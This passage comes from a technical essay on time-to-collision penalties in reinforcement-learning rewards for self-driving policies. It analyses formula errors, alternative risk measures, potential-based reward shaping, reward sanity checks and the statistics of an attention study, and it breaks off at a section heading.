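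Even a correct closing speed can't show whether two vehicles will collide. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 10 m/s past a parked car that is 20 m ahead and 3 m to the side. The distance is shrinking at 9.9 m/s, although the ego vehicle will pass safely. A proper test looks for the first time t at which the vehicles touch. If we treat them as circles whose radii add up to R, that is the smallest positive solution of |**r** + **v**t| = R:

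t = [−**r** · **v** − √((**r** · **v**)² − |**v**|²(|**r**|² − R²))] / |**v**|²

If the expression under the root is negative, the circles never touch. With R = 2 m, the expression is negative for the parked car. For rectangular outlines, a simulator can move both vehicles forward in small steps and check for overlap.

The code behind the attention study may do this correctly, since Benabdelouahad and colleagues refer to overlapping outlines and say they follow V-Max's evaluation procedure. If the code matches the printed formula, however, the policy learned little from the penalty about crossing and oncoming traffic. The study's measure of collision risk would have the same fault, because it uses the same TTC.

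The formulas printed in other papers contain similar errors. Cho and Behl divide distance by the absolute difference between the two speeds. In their tests, the other vehicle starts on the far side of a crossroads and drives towards the Apollo car. If both travel at the same speed, the formula gives an infinite TTC and the learner gets no reward for a head-on approach. Tang and colleagues multiply each vehicle's speed by the sine of its angle to the route, but the component along the route requires the cosine.

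Distelzweig and colleagues calculate TTC only to the vehicle ahead, as the gap along the lane divided by the closing speed. This is reliable when following another vehicle, but only the collision penalty accounts for crossing traffic. Selim and colleagues check TTC for every tracked object, moving or stationary.

### What a correct TTC still misses

Tailgating is the best-known risk that TTC fails to capture. Two cars travelling 10 m apart at 30 m/s (108 km/h) have an infinite TTC because the distance between them isn't shrinking. If the leading car brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower brakes equally hard one second later, they collide about 2.2 seconds after the leading car starts braking. TTC doesn't fall below 1.5 seconds until 0.9 seconds after the leading car starts braking, when the follower has almost no time left to prevent the crash.

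Tailgating can look harmless in a simulator. A policy that reacts within one 0.1-second time step and brakes as hard as the car ahead would stop with 7 m to spare. It could learn to follow at distances that would be unsafe with slower sensors or weaker brakes, and a TTC term would not discourage this behavior.

The assumption of constant velocity fails when vehicles turn. On a bend with a radius of 50 m, a car at 10 m/s moves about 2.2 m sideways from its straight-line forecast within 1.5 seconds, more than half the width of a typical lane. An oncoming car keeping to its lane can therefore appear to be on a collision course. Conversely, a car waiting to turn left across the ego vehicle's path has no finite TTC until it starts to move.

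TTC also does not capture near misses between vehicles that cross the same spot in quick succession. If the ego vehicle clears an intersection half a second before a lorry passes through it, a constant-velocity projection correctly predicts no collision, so TTC is infinite throughout, although a slight delay could have caused a serious crash.

At very low speeds, TTC exaggerates the danger. A car creeping forward at 1 m/s, one metre behind a stationary queue, has a TTC of 1 second but needs to brake at only 0.5 m/s² to stop in time. A fixed penalty for any TTC below 1.5 seconds would be as large here as in a fast approach.

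Finally, TTC doesn't indicate which vehicle should act. When a faster car approaches from behind, its driver is normally responsible for braking, but TTC is the same for both vehicles. If the term covers vehicles behind, the ego vehicle is penalized for the other car's approach and can reduce the penalty by speeding up. If the term excludes them, it doesn't penalize the policy for moving into the path of a faster car.

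The V-Max driving score counts only TTC to vehicles ahead and assigns fault for collisions. Under its rules, a stopped ego vehicle is never at fault, and hitting a stopped vehicle is always the ego vehicle's fault. Otherwise, the ego vehicle is at fault if it hits something with its front or is straddling lanes, but not if something hits its rear. A reward function could use similar rules to decide which close approaches to penalise, but the rules would have to be adapted to apply before contact.

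### Other measures of danger

Other measures fill some of these gaps. Foretellix's *Introduction to Safety Metrics*, part of the documentation for a simulation testing tool, lists a modified TTC, time headway and required deceleration alongside ordinary TTC.

Modified TTC also accounts for the vehicles' current accelerations. In the tailgating example, it drops from infinity to 1.8 seconds as soon as the leading car brakes, before any closing speed has built up. While both cars hold their speed, it stays infinite, as ordinary TTC does, and so doesn't reflect the short gap between them.

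Time headway is the gap divided by the ego vehicle's own speed, or roughly the time it takes to reach the point where the vehicle ahead is now. For the tailgating car it is 0.33 seconds, far below the two seconds that driving instructors often recommend. Delavari and colleagues found headway rewards used specifically to discourage tailgating, and one of the papers they reviewed combined headway with a TTC penalty. Headway does not account for whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Abouelazm and colleagues prefer TTC for this reason, because a low TTC usually calls for an immediate response, while a short headway may not.

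Distance terms can play a similar role. *VILTA* (2026) describes a reward without TTC. It encourages a following distance that depends on speed and adds a penalty that rises sharply when a vehicle in any direction comes too close. Shu and colleagues add penalties based on inverse distance to their TTC terms, so a tailgating car is still penalized when it matches the speed of the car ahead.

Required deceleration is the constant braking needed to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead, assuming that it keeps its speed:

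required deceleration = closing speed² / (2 × gap)

It distinguishes approaches with the same TTC but different closing speeds, and it is low for the creeping car. But it is zero for the tailgating car, because it too depends on the current closing speed.

Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. It detects the narrow miss at the intersection, where it is 0.5 seconds. It is known only after the second vehicle arrives, so the reward must either be delayed until then or use a prediction. Delavari and colleagues describe a similar reward term, based on the time between the ego vehicle leaving a conflict area and another vehicle reaching it.

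Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) asks whether the ego vehicle could still avoid a crash if the vehicle ahead suddenly braked as hard as possible. For two vehicles in one lane, it requires a gap of at least:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the vehicle behind, u the speed of the one ahead, and ρ the reaction time. The formula assumes that the vehicle behind accelerates at up to a during the reaction time and then brakes at b or harder, while the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than B. If d is negative, the required gap is zero.

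The table compares four measures in four situations. The RSS column uses a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s².

| Situation | TTC | Headway | Required deceleration | Gap required by RSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailgating: both at 30 m/s, 10 m apart | Infinite | 0.33 s | 0 | 23 m |
| Closing in: ego at 20 m/s, other at 10 m/s, 30 m apart | 3 s | 1.5 s | 1.7 m/s² | 29.8 m |
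| Other car pulling away: ego at 20 m/s, other at 25 m/s, 8 m apart | Infinite | 0.4 s | 0 | 0 |
| Creeping: ego at 1 m/s, other stopped, 1 m apart | 1 s | 1 s | 0.5 m/s² | 0.2 m |

Of these measures, only RSS flags the tailgating car without also flagging the car that is pulling away. But its result depends heavily on the assumed values. With a reaction time of one second, the required gap in the tailgating case rises from 23 m to 60 m, and even the creeping car would be too close.

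RSS also has rules for sideways distance and right of way, and it assigns responsibility. In a single lane, for example, the vehicle behind must keep the gap. That addresses the question of approaching traffic that TTC leaves open. Engineers usually use RSS to check the planner's output. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues knew of no leading reinforcement learning method for driving that had built RSS into the reward.

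## Does the term change which policy is best, or only how fast it is learned?

Depending on its formula, a TTC term could change which policy earns the highest return, so that even a fully trained car keeps wider margins. Or it could leave the ranking of policies unchanged and only help the learner find the best one sooner. Faster learning is enough if the term is added only because crashes are too rare to learn from, but if the aim is to make the car keep its distance, the term has to change which policy is best.

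### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping means adding rewards that guide learning to the rewards that define the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into its main danger in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal and it learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward repeatedly.

A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping that rules this out. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and adds this to the reward at each step:

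F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the step, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the discount factor. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states the theorem that this addition leaves the set of best policies unchanged.

The proof is a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Over three steps, the discounted shaping rewards are:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

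After T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). In a task that never ends, γᵀ shrinks to zero, so as long as the potential is bounded, shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and the ranking of policies stays the same. The cyclist gains nothing by riding in a loop, because it loses on the way back whatever it earned on the way out. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the ranking is preserved even when the potential is badly chosen.

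When a driving episode ends, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) can change the best policy if it differs between endings. The usual remedy is to set the potential to zero in every final state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) also applies this to episodes that stop at a time limit. In V-Max, nearly all successful episodes end this way.

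By the theorem's converse, no other shaping term that depends only on the transition preserves the best policy in every environment, apart from trivial changes such as rescaling the whole reward. In a particular environment, another term may still leave the best policy unchanged, for example if it is a penalty too small to change any decision.

### A potential-based TTC term

The TTC penalties in published driving rewards can change which policy is best, because they are not potential-based shaping. Potential-based shaping adds the same total reward to any two drives that start in the same state, end in the same state and last equally long. A penalty at every step below the TTC threshold subtracts more from the drive that spends longer there, so it changes the goal.

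To see what a potential-based version would do, take the linear ramp that Benabdelouahad and colleagues used as a penalty and make it the potential instead:

Φ = −0.2 × max(0, 1 − TTC/1.5)

The table shows a car closing in on another and then backing off. To keep the table short, TTC changes faster than it usually would in tenth-of-a-second steps. The table uses γ = 1.

| TTC after the step | Potential | Ordinary penalty | Potential-based term |
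|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s (start) | 0 | | |
| 1.2 s | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 0.9 s | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| 0.6 s | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| 0.9 s | −0.08 | −0.08 | +0.04 |
| 1.2 s | −0.04 | −0.04 | +0.04 |
| 1.5 s | 0 | 0 | +0.04 |
| Total | | −0.36 | 0 |

Setting γ to 0.99 changes the entries in the last column by at most about 0.001, and their discounted sum is still exactly zero. If the car had stayed at 0.6 seconds for ten more steps, the ordinary penalty would have subtracted another 1.2, while the potential-based term would have subtracted almost nothing.

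As the agent approaches a crash, the potential-based term subtracts up to 0.19 from the reward. On the step of the collision, it adds all of this back, because the final state must have a potential of zero. The separate collision penalty still applies. A designer who finds this odd and leaves the potential at −0.2 on contact in effect raises the collision penalty by 0.2, which changes the goal again.

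The potential-based term gives the learner earlier feedback. The learner loses reward on the step in which TTC falls and regains it as soon as the car backs off, rather than having to wait for a crash. But a policy that passes other cars at 0.6 seconds and one that never goes below 3 seconds earn the same total from the term, so the shaped reward penalizes small margins only if the rest of the reward does. Müller and Kudenko make a similar point that potential-based shaping cannot create an incentive to finish in the right place, so that incentive has to come from the original reward.

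Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner that receives potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potential added to its value estimates. Shaping with a TTC potential therefore acts as an initial guess that close approaches are bad, which experience then corrects. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that this equivalence carries over to neural networks. If training stops before a network reaches the best policy, the network might keep some of the initial caution, but the theorem is no reason to count on this.

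The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning either. Müller and Kudenko gave a simple learner the ideal potential, the true value of each state, on a 25-by-25 grid. It learned quickly when its value estimates started at zero, but when they started at 1 or −1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared ordinary and potential-based shaping on a simulated humanoid robot and found that the potential-based kind sped up learning only marginally. However, the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to their weights, which made them easier to tune. That could matter for TTC, where designers have chosen weights from 0.1 to 200.

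Another way to guide learning without a lasting change of goal is to shrink the extra reward to zero by the end of training, a method that *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) credits to Behboudian and colleagues. In 2022 they also showed that the best policy can change under an earlier method, which was meant to convert any reward into potential-based form and so would include an ordinary TTC penalty. Some designers deliberately give up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023), for example, leaves non-zero potentials in final states because this can have a stronger effect on learning speed.

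### Eight checks on a reward function

If a TTC penalty changes the goal, we need a way to judge whether the new goal is better. Knox and colleagues devised eight sanity checks for this. They applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of the papers in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers.

| Check | What signals a problem | Result for driving rewards |
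|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward guides behaviour instead of measuring outcomes, with no guarantee that this is harmless | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping. Eight of these were studied in detail, and none of the eight separated it from the true reward |
| Preference orderings | The reward ranks two drives differently from people | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash above staying parked |
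| Indifference points | The reward makes too much risk worthwhile | All 9 failed |
| Learnable loopholes | Trained policies exploit the reward | No catastrophic cases. One racing policy stuck to the centre of the track at the expense of a better line |
| Missing attributes | The reward omits something people care about | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
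| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the reward until the policy looks right | All 8 papers whose researchers described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits the discount factor, time step or ending rules | 9 of 10 papers |

Failing any of the first four checks shows a flaw. Failing any of the others is a warning.

Knox and colleagues would probably count a TTC penalty as shaping, since their examples include a penalty for getting close to other vehicles and a reward for keeping away from them. They object that a policy can give up real performance to score better on such terms. If a reward weights fuel use and crashes correctly, using more fuel to avoid a crash is an improvement. But if it also includes a term for a habit that merely tends to accompany good driving, a policy can score higher on that term while driving worse overall.

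The indifference point goes further than the ranking of a crash against a parked car and asks how much risk the reward makes worthwhile. It uses three outcomes: a crash halfway, a car that never leaves its parking space, and a successful trip. Let G be the return of each and p the chance of success. Driving and staying parked are equally good when:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

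Knox and colleagues give an example with returns of −5 for staying parked, 10 for success and −10 for a crash. The equation gives p = 0.25, so this reward favours driving even if three trips in four end in a crash. To make the result easier to judge, they convert it into distance per collision:

distance per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

The fraction is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 adds the half-trip that ends in the crash. With 1 km trips, the example gives 0.83 km per collision.

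They then compared the nine driving rewards with American crash statistics. None of the nine required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even under the most cautious reward, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for such a driver and still be acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.

A defender of these rewards could answer that a realistic collision penalty would prevent a policy from learning to drive. An untrained policy crashes constantly, so it would soon learn to avoid the penalty by not moving. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen and suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the policy improves.

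### The indifference point with and without the TTC term

The same method shows how much difference the TTC term makes in the attention study. Following Knox and colleagues, the calculation leaves out discounting at first. It assumes the following:

- A trip lasts the full 80 steps. In a successful one, the car advances, drives comfortably and obeys the speed limit at every step, and never comes within 1.5 seconds of a collision.
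- The crash comes at step 40, after an equally smooth drive.
- The idle car stands still throughout, nobody hits it, and it counts as comfortable. Charraut and colleagues judge comfort by quantities such as acceleration and rate of turn, which are zero for a stationary car.
- The TTC penalties on the way to the crash add up to 1.5. This lies between the 1.4 worked out earlier for driving into a stopped car and the 1.6 that results if the step of contact counts.

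| Reward | Success | Crash halfway | Standing still | Driving is better if the chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 | −1 | 0 | Never better |
| Minimal | 16 | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| Complete, without its TTC term | 32 | 15 | 16 | 5.9% |
| Complete | 32 | 13.5 | 16 | 13.5% |

Under the basic reward, a car gains nothing by moving, which fits the timid driving that Charraut and colleagues observed. Under the minimal reward, even a certain crash scores higher than standing still. The complete reward puts the three outcomes in the right order, but only because the comfort term gives the idle car 16 points. The TTC term then raises the chance of success needed to make setting off worthwhile from about 6% to about 14%, so the reward still favours setting off when six trips in seven will end in a crash. If a trip covers 80 m, the distance per collision at that threshold rises from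 45 m to about 53 m.

To see how large the penalties would have to be, let K be everything the car loses by crashing, apart from future reward. The complete reward breaks even at K = 16p/(1 − p). K is now 2.5, with 1 from the collision penalty and 1.5 from the TTC term. The V-Max policies already avoid collisions in about 98% of scenes. K would have to be 784 for the reward to require even that rate, which would still allow a collision every 4 km. Making up the difference with the TTC term alone would mean raising its weight from 0.2 to about 100. A single step at a TTC of 1.4 seconds would then cancel the reward from 17 steps of good driving, so the car would rarely join a queue.

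These results depend most on the assumptions about comfort. If a stationary car did not count as comfortable, standing still would earn nothing and crashing would again earn more. If the moving car were comfortable only half the time, the required chance of success would be 38% without the TTC term and 45% with it. The results also depend on when the crash happens, since a car that crashes at 4.7 seconds or later earns more than one that stands still, even with the TTC term.

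Discounting makes the picture worse. Knox and colleagues leave it out because they regard it as part of the learning method and not of the goal. But the policy trains on discounted returns, and with the V-Max discount factor of 0.99 these are:

| Reward | Success | Crash halfway | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 11.0 | 5.9 | 0 |
| Complete, without its TTC term | 22.1 | 12.6 | 11.0 |
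| Complete | 22.1 | 11.5 | 11.0 |

Now crashing scores higher than standing still under all three rewards. The car that crashes collects its points early, at twice the rate of the idle car, and the idle car earns half of its points in the last four seconds, when they count for less. The TTC term narrows the gap from 1.5 points to 0.5.

The result depends heavily on how the training code treats the end of a scene. If it treats the time limit as only an interruption, the critic's estimates include the reward the car would collect by driving on, or standing still, forever. A crash then loses far more reward, and the required chance of success becomes 27% without the TTC term and 30% with it. The calculation omits Soft Actor-Critic's bonus for varied actions, which also stops at a crash and could shift the figures either way.

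Even the V-Max policy trained on the minimal reward collides in fewer than 2% of scenes, because driving safely earns more than crashing or standing still. The size of the penalties matters when the safer action means giving up some reward. In the earlier example, a car with four seconds left can stop for one second or drive on and risk an immediate crash. Under the minimal reward, driving on is worthwhile as long as the chance of a crash is below 22%. Under the complete reward without its TTC term, the limit is 12%, since the stopped car keeps its comfort reward and a crash forfeits more. The TTC penalties on the way to a crash lower the limit to 11%. It falls to 9% if driving on brings a near miss even when the car avoids a crash, such as the approach to 0.6 seconds in the table above. Most of the term's effect in this example therefore comes from reducing the reward for near misses.

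### When a changed goal is what the engineer wants

Changing the goal, treated so far as a risk, could also be a correction. The original goal was arguably wrong to treat a near-miss that ends well as no worse than keeping well clear. Knox and colleagues include passenger experience among the things a driving reward should measure. They note that a passenger whose driver brakes late may be briefly afraid, not knowing whether the driver has seen the obstacle, even if the car was never in danger. Pedestrians and other drivers presumably dislike near-misses too. The V-Max driving score also treats low TTC as a fault in its own right. Keeping TTC above 0.95 seconds has a weight of 5 out of 19 in the part of the score that averages driving quality, the same as progress along the route.

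If near-misses are bad in themselves, potential-based shaping is the wrong tool, since it would cancel the preference the engineer wants to create. A penalty at every step is the natural choice, but the engineer must then decide how large to make it. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, based on what people would pay to obtain or avoid it. Transport agencies already do this for the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Engineers could ask passengers in a survey what they would pay to avoid a fright. Nothing in the attention study suggests that its weight of 0.2 came from any such estimate.

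A near-miss penalty can also stand in for crashes that the simulator fails to produce, for instance because its cars see perfectly and react at once. The right size for the penalty then depends on how often near-misses turn into crashes, which varies enormously between drivers. The early Swedish studies estimated around one crash per 100,000 serious conflicts for human drivers at urban intersections. The best V-Max policy went below a TTC of 0.95 seconds in 7.5% of scenes and collided in 1.7%, so as many as one in four of its near-miss scenes may have ended in a crash. In the complete reward, the approach to a TTC of 0.6 seconds loses 0.36 points, about a fiftieth of the 17 points lost in a crash halfway through, before any TTC penalties. As an estimate of the chance that a near-miss becomes a crash, a fiftieth is far too high for the human drivers and probably too low for the policy.

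There is a strong case for including near-misses in the goal, but a weaker one for measuring them by TTC, which flags a car creeping up to a queue and misses a tailgating one. An engineer could therefore add a carefully weighted near-miss penalty to the goal and use a separate, potential-based TTC term to speed up learning. Potential-based shaping does not change which policy is best for a given goal, so the TTC term would not interfere with the penalty.

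## Does a time-to-collision term change what the network attends to?

Benabdelouahad and colleagues provide the most direct evidence in a June 2026 study comparing three V-Max policies. They found that the policy with a TTC term in its reward gave neighbours more attention than a policy without one, even when no collision threatened. They call this raised level a "vigilance prior".

The averages differ in that direction, but it is much less clear that the TTC term caused the difference. The policies also differed in other ways, and the study's most striking figure, a 151% gap, comes only from scenes in which the gap was positive.

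### How the study measured attention

The basic reward only penalises violations, the minimal one adds progress and route terms, and the complete one adds comfort, speed and TTC terms. All three policies process their 280 input tokens with the same type of attention layer, which is part of a Perceiver encoder. The V-Max version that Charraut and colleagues describe has 16 queries and two attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention calculation, so each time step produces at least 32 sets of attention weights. The study reduces these to one share for each of five categories: neighbours, road, route, traffic lights and ego vehicle. This makes the results easier to read, but it could hide a single query that attends mainly to neighbours.

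Benabdelouahad and colleagues ran the complete and minimal policies on 50 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, but the basic policy on only three. At each time step they recorded the attention shares and a collision-risk score derived from TTC. They call a time step calm if its score is below 0.2.

Attention can be correlated with risk only in scenes where the risk changes. The scene with the most recorded violations (48) couldn't be used because its risk stayed close to the maximum throughout. The team therefore limited the correlations to scenes in which the risk score had a standard deviation above 0.2, which left 31 of the 50 scenes for the complete policy and 28 for the minimal one.

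### Attention rises with risk, with or without a TTC term

The team used a rank correlation to test whether a policy attends more to its neighbours as risk rises. The correlation is 1 if higher risk always goes with higher attention, −1 if it always goes with lower attention, and near 0 if there is no consistent relation. It was only 0.088 when they pooled the time steps of all scenes, and 0.291 when they calculated it within each scene and averaged the results.

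Pooling gives a lower figure because scenes differ in their usual level of attention. Here is an invented example with three moments from each of two scenes:

| Scene | Risk score | Attention to neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Busy junction | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 10%, 11%, 12% |
| Nearly empty road | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 3%, 4%, 5% |

Within each scene, the correlation between attention and risk is 1. Across all six moments it is −0.54, because the junction has more vehicles to attend to and happens to be the safer scene.

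The real scenes differ in the same way. In calm moments, the complete policy gave neighbours 14.4% of its attention in scene 2 but only 4.2% in scene 16. At high risk, it gave them an average of 6.8% across all scenes, less than half the calm figure for scene 2.

The same problem arises in studies that measure the same people repeatedly. In *Repeated Measures Correlation*, Bakdash and Marusich (2017) warn that an ordinary correlation over such data can be badly biased, because the measurements are not independent and the pattern between people may differ from the pattern within each person. Their method fits one slope for all individuals, which would suit the driving data less well because the correlation was positive in some scenes and negative in others. Benabdelouahad and colleagues averaged separate correlations, which doesn't require a shared slope.

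They averaged the correlations with Fisher's z-transform, which stretches the scale near its ends:

z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))

Here ρ is the correlation within one scene. The method averages the z values and converts the result back to a correlation. For example, correlations of 0.9 and 0.1 become z values of 1.47 and 0.10, and their average, 0.79, converts back to 0.66. A plain average would be 0.5. The transform gives strong correlations more weight because they vary less by chance.

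An average correlation of 0.291 is still modest, since its square implies that risk accounts for about 8% of the variation in the attention ranks. The correlation also varied widely between scenes. It was above 0.5 for the complete policy in 16 scenes, so if the average covers the 31 scenes with enough variation in risk, the other 15 must average close to zero or below.

The reaction to risk does not depend on a TTC term. In scene 2, the only scene for which the study reports all three correlations, they were 0.77 for the complete and minimal policies and 0.99 for the basic one. A collision penalty was evidently enough. I would not read the 0.99 as a stronger reaction, because the basic policy's episode ended early, after 39 time steps, and any two quantities that climb steadily over a short period have a rank correlation near 1. The study reports all three correlations as significant at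 the 1% level, but neighbouring time steps are only a tenth of a second apart and nearly identical, so 80 steps contain far fewer than 80 independent observations.

The averages over many scenes agree with this:

| Attention to neighbours | Complete | Minimal | Complete ÷ minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 3.9% | 2.5% | 1.56 |
| High risk | 6.8% | 4.6% | 1.48 |
| All time steps | 5.6% | 4.2% | 1.33 |

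From low to high risk, attention to neighbours grew by a factor of 1.7 under the complete reward and 1.8 under the minimal one, so the proportional increase was at least as large without a TTC term. Attention was higher under the complete reward at both low and high risk, so the "vigilance" in calm moments is only part of a general difference.

The gap over all time steps is smaller than the gap at either level of risk. The most likely explanation is that the minimal policy spent more of its time at high risk, which raised its average.

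It is also unclear what the networks react to. A low TTC usually means that another vehicle is near, so a network that attended to near vehicles regardless of their motion would also produce a positive correlation. The probing study by Jeon and colleagues gives some reason to suspect that the networks do this, since the internal features of their policies did not clearly separate approaching vehicles from departing ones.

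Benabdelouahad and colleagues also calculated the entropy of the five shares, which is higher when attention is spread more evenly. Entropy rose slightly, from 1.77 bits in calm moments to 1.80 in dangerous ones, out of a maximum of 2.32, although they had expected danger to narrow the network's focus. They attribute the rise to attention moving from the road, which has the largest share, to neighbours, which have a small one. The reported p-value, below 0.0001, appears to come from a test that assumes time steps are independent, a mistake their within-scene correlations avoid.

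### Scenes where the two policies reacted in opposite ways

The study puts particular weight on scenes where attention to neighbours rose with risk under the complete reward and fell under the minimal one. This happened in five of the 16 scenes in which the complete policy's correlation was strong. The study gives figures for three scenes:

| Scene | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | +0.61 | −0.39 |
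| 0 | +0.62 | −0.08 |
| 27 | +0.30 | −0.46 |

Only scene 23 is a clear example. In scene 0, the minimal policy's correlation is practically zero. In scene 27, the complete policy's correlation is below 0.5, the supposed threshold for a strong correlation.

The count also starts from scenes in which the complete policy had high correlations. Some of those correlations are high partly by chance, so we would expect almost any second policy to look weaker in the same scenes. A fair count would also start from the scenes in which the minimal policy's correlations were highest and measure how often the complete policy's correlations went in the opposite direction.

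Benabdelouahad and colleagues suggest that, under threat, the minimal policy attends to the road to plan a way around the danger, while the complete policy habitually attends to other vehicles. This is possible, but correlations can't distinguish it from other explanations. One test would be whether the minimal policy steers around obstacles more often in these scenes.

### Where the extra attention came from

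Attention shares sum to one, so a larger share for neighbours means a smaller share for other inputs. The table gives the average shares for the two policies that drove all 50 scenes. The row for traffic lights and the ego vehicle is the remainder after subtracting the other rows from the total.

| Input | Share if all tokens had equal weight | Complete | Minimal | Complete ÷ minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
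| Neighbours | 14.3% | 5.6% | 4.2% | 1.33 |
| Road | 71.4% | 52.1% | 42.7% | 1.22 |
| Traffic lights and ego vehicle | 10.7% | 25.9% | 19.6% | 1.32 |
| Route | 3.6% | 16.4% | 33.5% | 0.49 |

The main difference is in attention to the route, which was twice as high in the minimal policy as in the complete policy. Benabdelouahad and colleagues interpret this as the TTC term redirecting attention from the route to moving threats, but only 1.4 of the 17.1 percentage points that the route lost went to neighbours. Another 9.4 went to the road, and 6.3 went to traffic lights and the ego vehicle.

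Most of those 1.4 points may come from the drop in attention to the route. In a softmax, lowering the scores of the route tokens raises the weights of all other tokens by the same factor. If the route's share falls from 33.5% to 16.4% and the other inputs keep their proportions, each of their shares grows by a factor of 83.6/66.5, or 1.26. That alone would raise the neighbours' share from 4.2% to 5.3%. The observed figure is 5.6%, so this effect could account for about three-quarters of the gap. The shares of traffic lights and the ego vehicle also grew just as much in proportion as the neighbours' share, although there is no obvious reason for a TTC term to increase attention to traffic lights.

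This calculation is approximate, because each share is an average over many queries and scenes. It also explains less of the difference at low risk, where the complete policy gave neighbours 1.56 times as much attention, well above 1.26. Unless the gap in attention to the route was also wider at low risk, some effect specific to neighbours remains.

The basic policy gave 7.1% of its attention to the route and 63.2% to the road. According to the study, this is because a policy with no reward for following the route relies on the shape of the road instead. However, these two figures come from three scenes, while the others come from 50. In scene 2, where all three policies can be compared directly, the road's share was 47.6% for the basic policy, 41.9% for the complete one and 40.2% for the minimal one. The basic policy still gave the road the largest share, but the differences were much smaller.

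Neighbours get little attention under either of the two main rewards. Even the complete policy gives them less than half the attention that 40 average tokens would receive. But the study reports that in the dangerous moments of scene 2, the complete policy gave a neighbour token five to eight times as much attention as a road token. With 40 neighbour tokens and 200 road tokens, neighbours would need to receive at least as much total attention as the road for this to be true.

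The corresponding claim for the minimal policy, that a neighbour token gets about as much attention as a route token, is even harder to accept. Neighbours would need four times the route's total share, which is impossible when the route has about 33%. Both claims would be more plausible if the calculation divided the neighbours' share by the eight vehicles instead of their 40 tokens, but they would then compare a whole vehicle with a single point of the road or route.

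### The calm-phase gap of 151%

The main evidence for a vigilance prior is a comparison of the two policies in calm moments. Of the 26 scenes with enough calm moments to compare under both policies, the complete policy gave neighbours more attention in 16. In the other ten, the gap was absent or reversed. The 151% figure is the average over the 16 scenes only.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this kind of selection circular analysis, which means choosing part of the data by a criterion that depends on the result and then measuring the result on the same data. If scenes are selected because their gap is positive, their average gap must be positive.

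The gap can also be large when there is no effect. Suppose the two policies did not differ systematically, and the ratio between them varied randomly from scene to scene, typically by a factor of 2.5 in either direction. Averaging only the scenes in which the complete policy had the higher value would then give a gap of about 150%.

The average gap over all 26 scenes must be between about 54% and 93%. The gaps in the 16 positive scenes average 151%, so they add up to 2,416 percentage points. The overall average is 93% if the gap was zero in each of the other ten scenes, and 54% if it was −100% in each, the lowest possible value.

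Even that would overstate the difference, because a percentage increase is larger than the decrease that reverses it. If attention rises from 2% to 4% in one scene and falls from 4% to 2% in another, the gaps are +100% and −50%. They average +25%, although both policies average 3% attention across the two scenes.

Small denominators make this worse. The study lists three scenes individually:

| Scene | Complete | Minimal | Gap in percentage points | Relative gap |
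|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.7 | +86% |
| 16 | 4.2% | 0.6% | 3.6 | +564% |
| 21 | 4.9% | 2.2% | 2.7 | +129% |

Scene 16 has by far the largest relative gap because the minimal policy gave neighbours only 0.6% of its attention there. In percentage points, its gap is about half that of scene 2. Excluding scene 16 lowers the average relative gap from 151% to about 123% over the remaining 15 scenes.

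The study calls these its top three scenes. They can't be the top three by relative gap, because the other 13 must average about 126%, which is higher than scene 2's gap. If they are the top three by gap in percentage points, the gap in every other scene was below about 2.7 points.

If each policy were equally likely to lead in any given scene, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 10, in either direction, would happen about 33% of the time by a sign test. The complete policy would have needed to lead in 19 of the 26 scenes for the probability to fall below 5%. This does not prove that there is no effect. The sign test ignores the size of the gaps, and 16 large leads against ten small reversals would be better evidence than the count suggests. A paired test on the differences in all 26 scenes, measured in percentage points or as log ratios, would take size into account.

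For now, the low-risk averages of 3.9% and 2.5% are a better summary than the 151% figure. The gap between them is 1.4 percentage points, or 56% in relative terms.

The risk score may also label some dangerous moments as calm if the code uses the printed closing-speed formula, which misses many crossing and oncoming vehicles. A policy that attended to an oncoming car would then appear vigilant in a calm moment, even though it was reacting to danger.

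### What else differed between the policies

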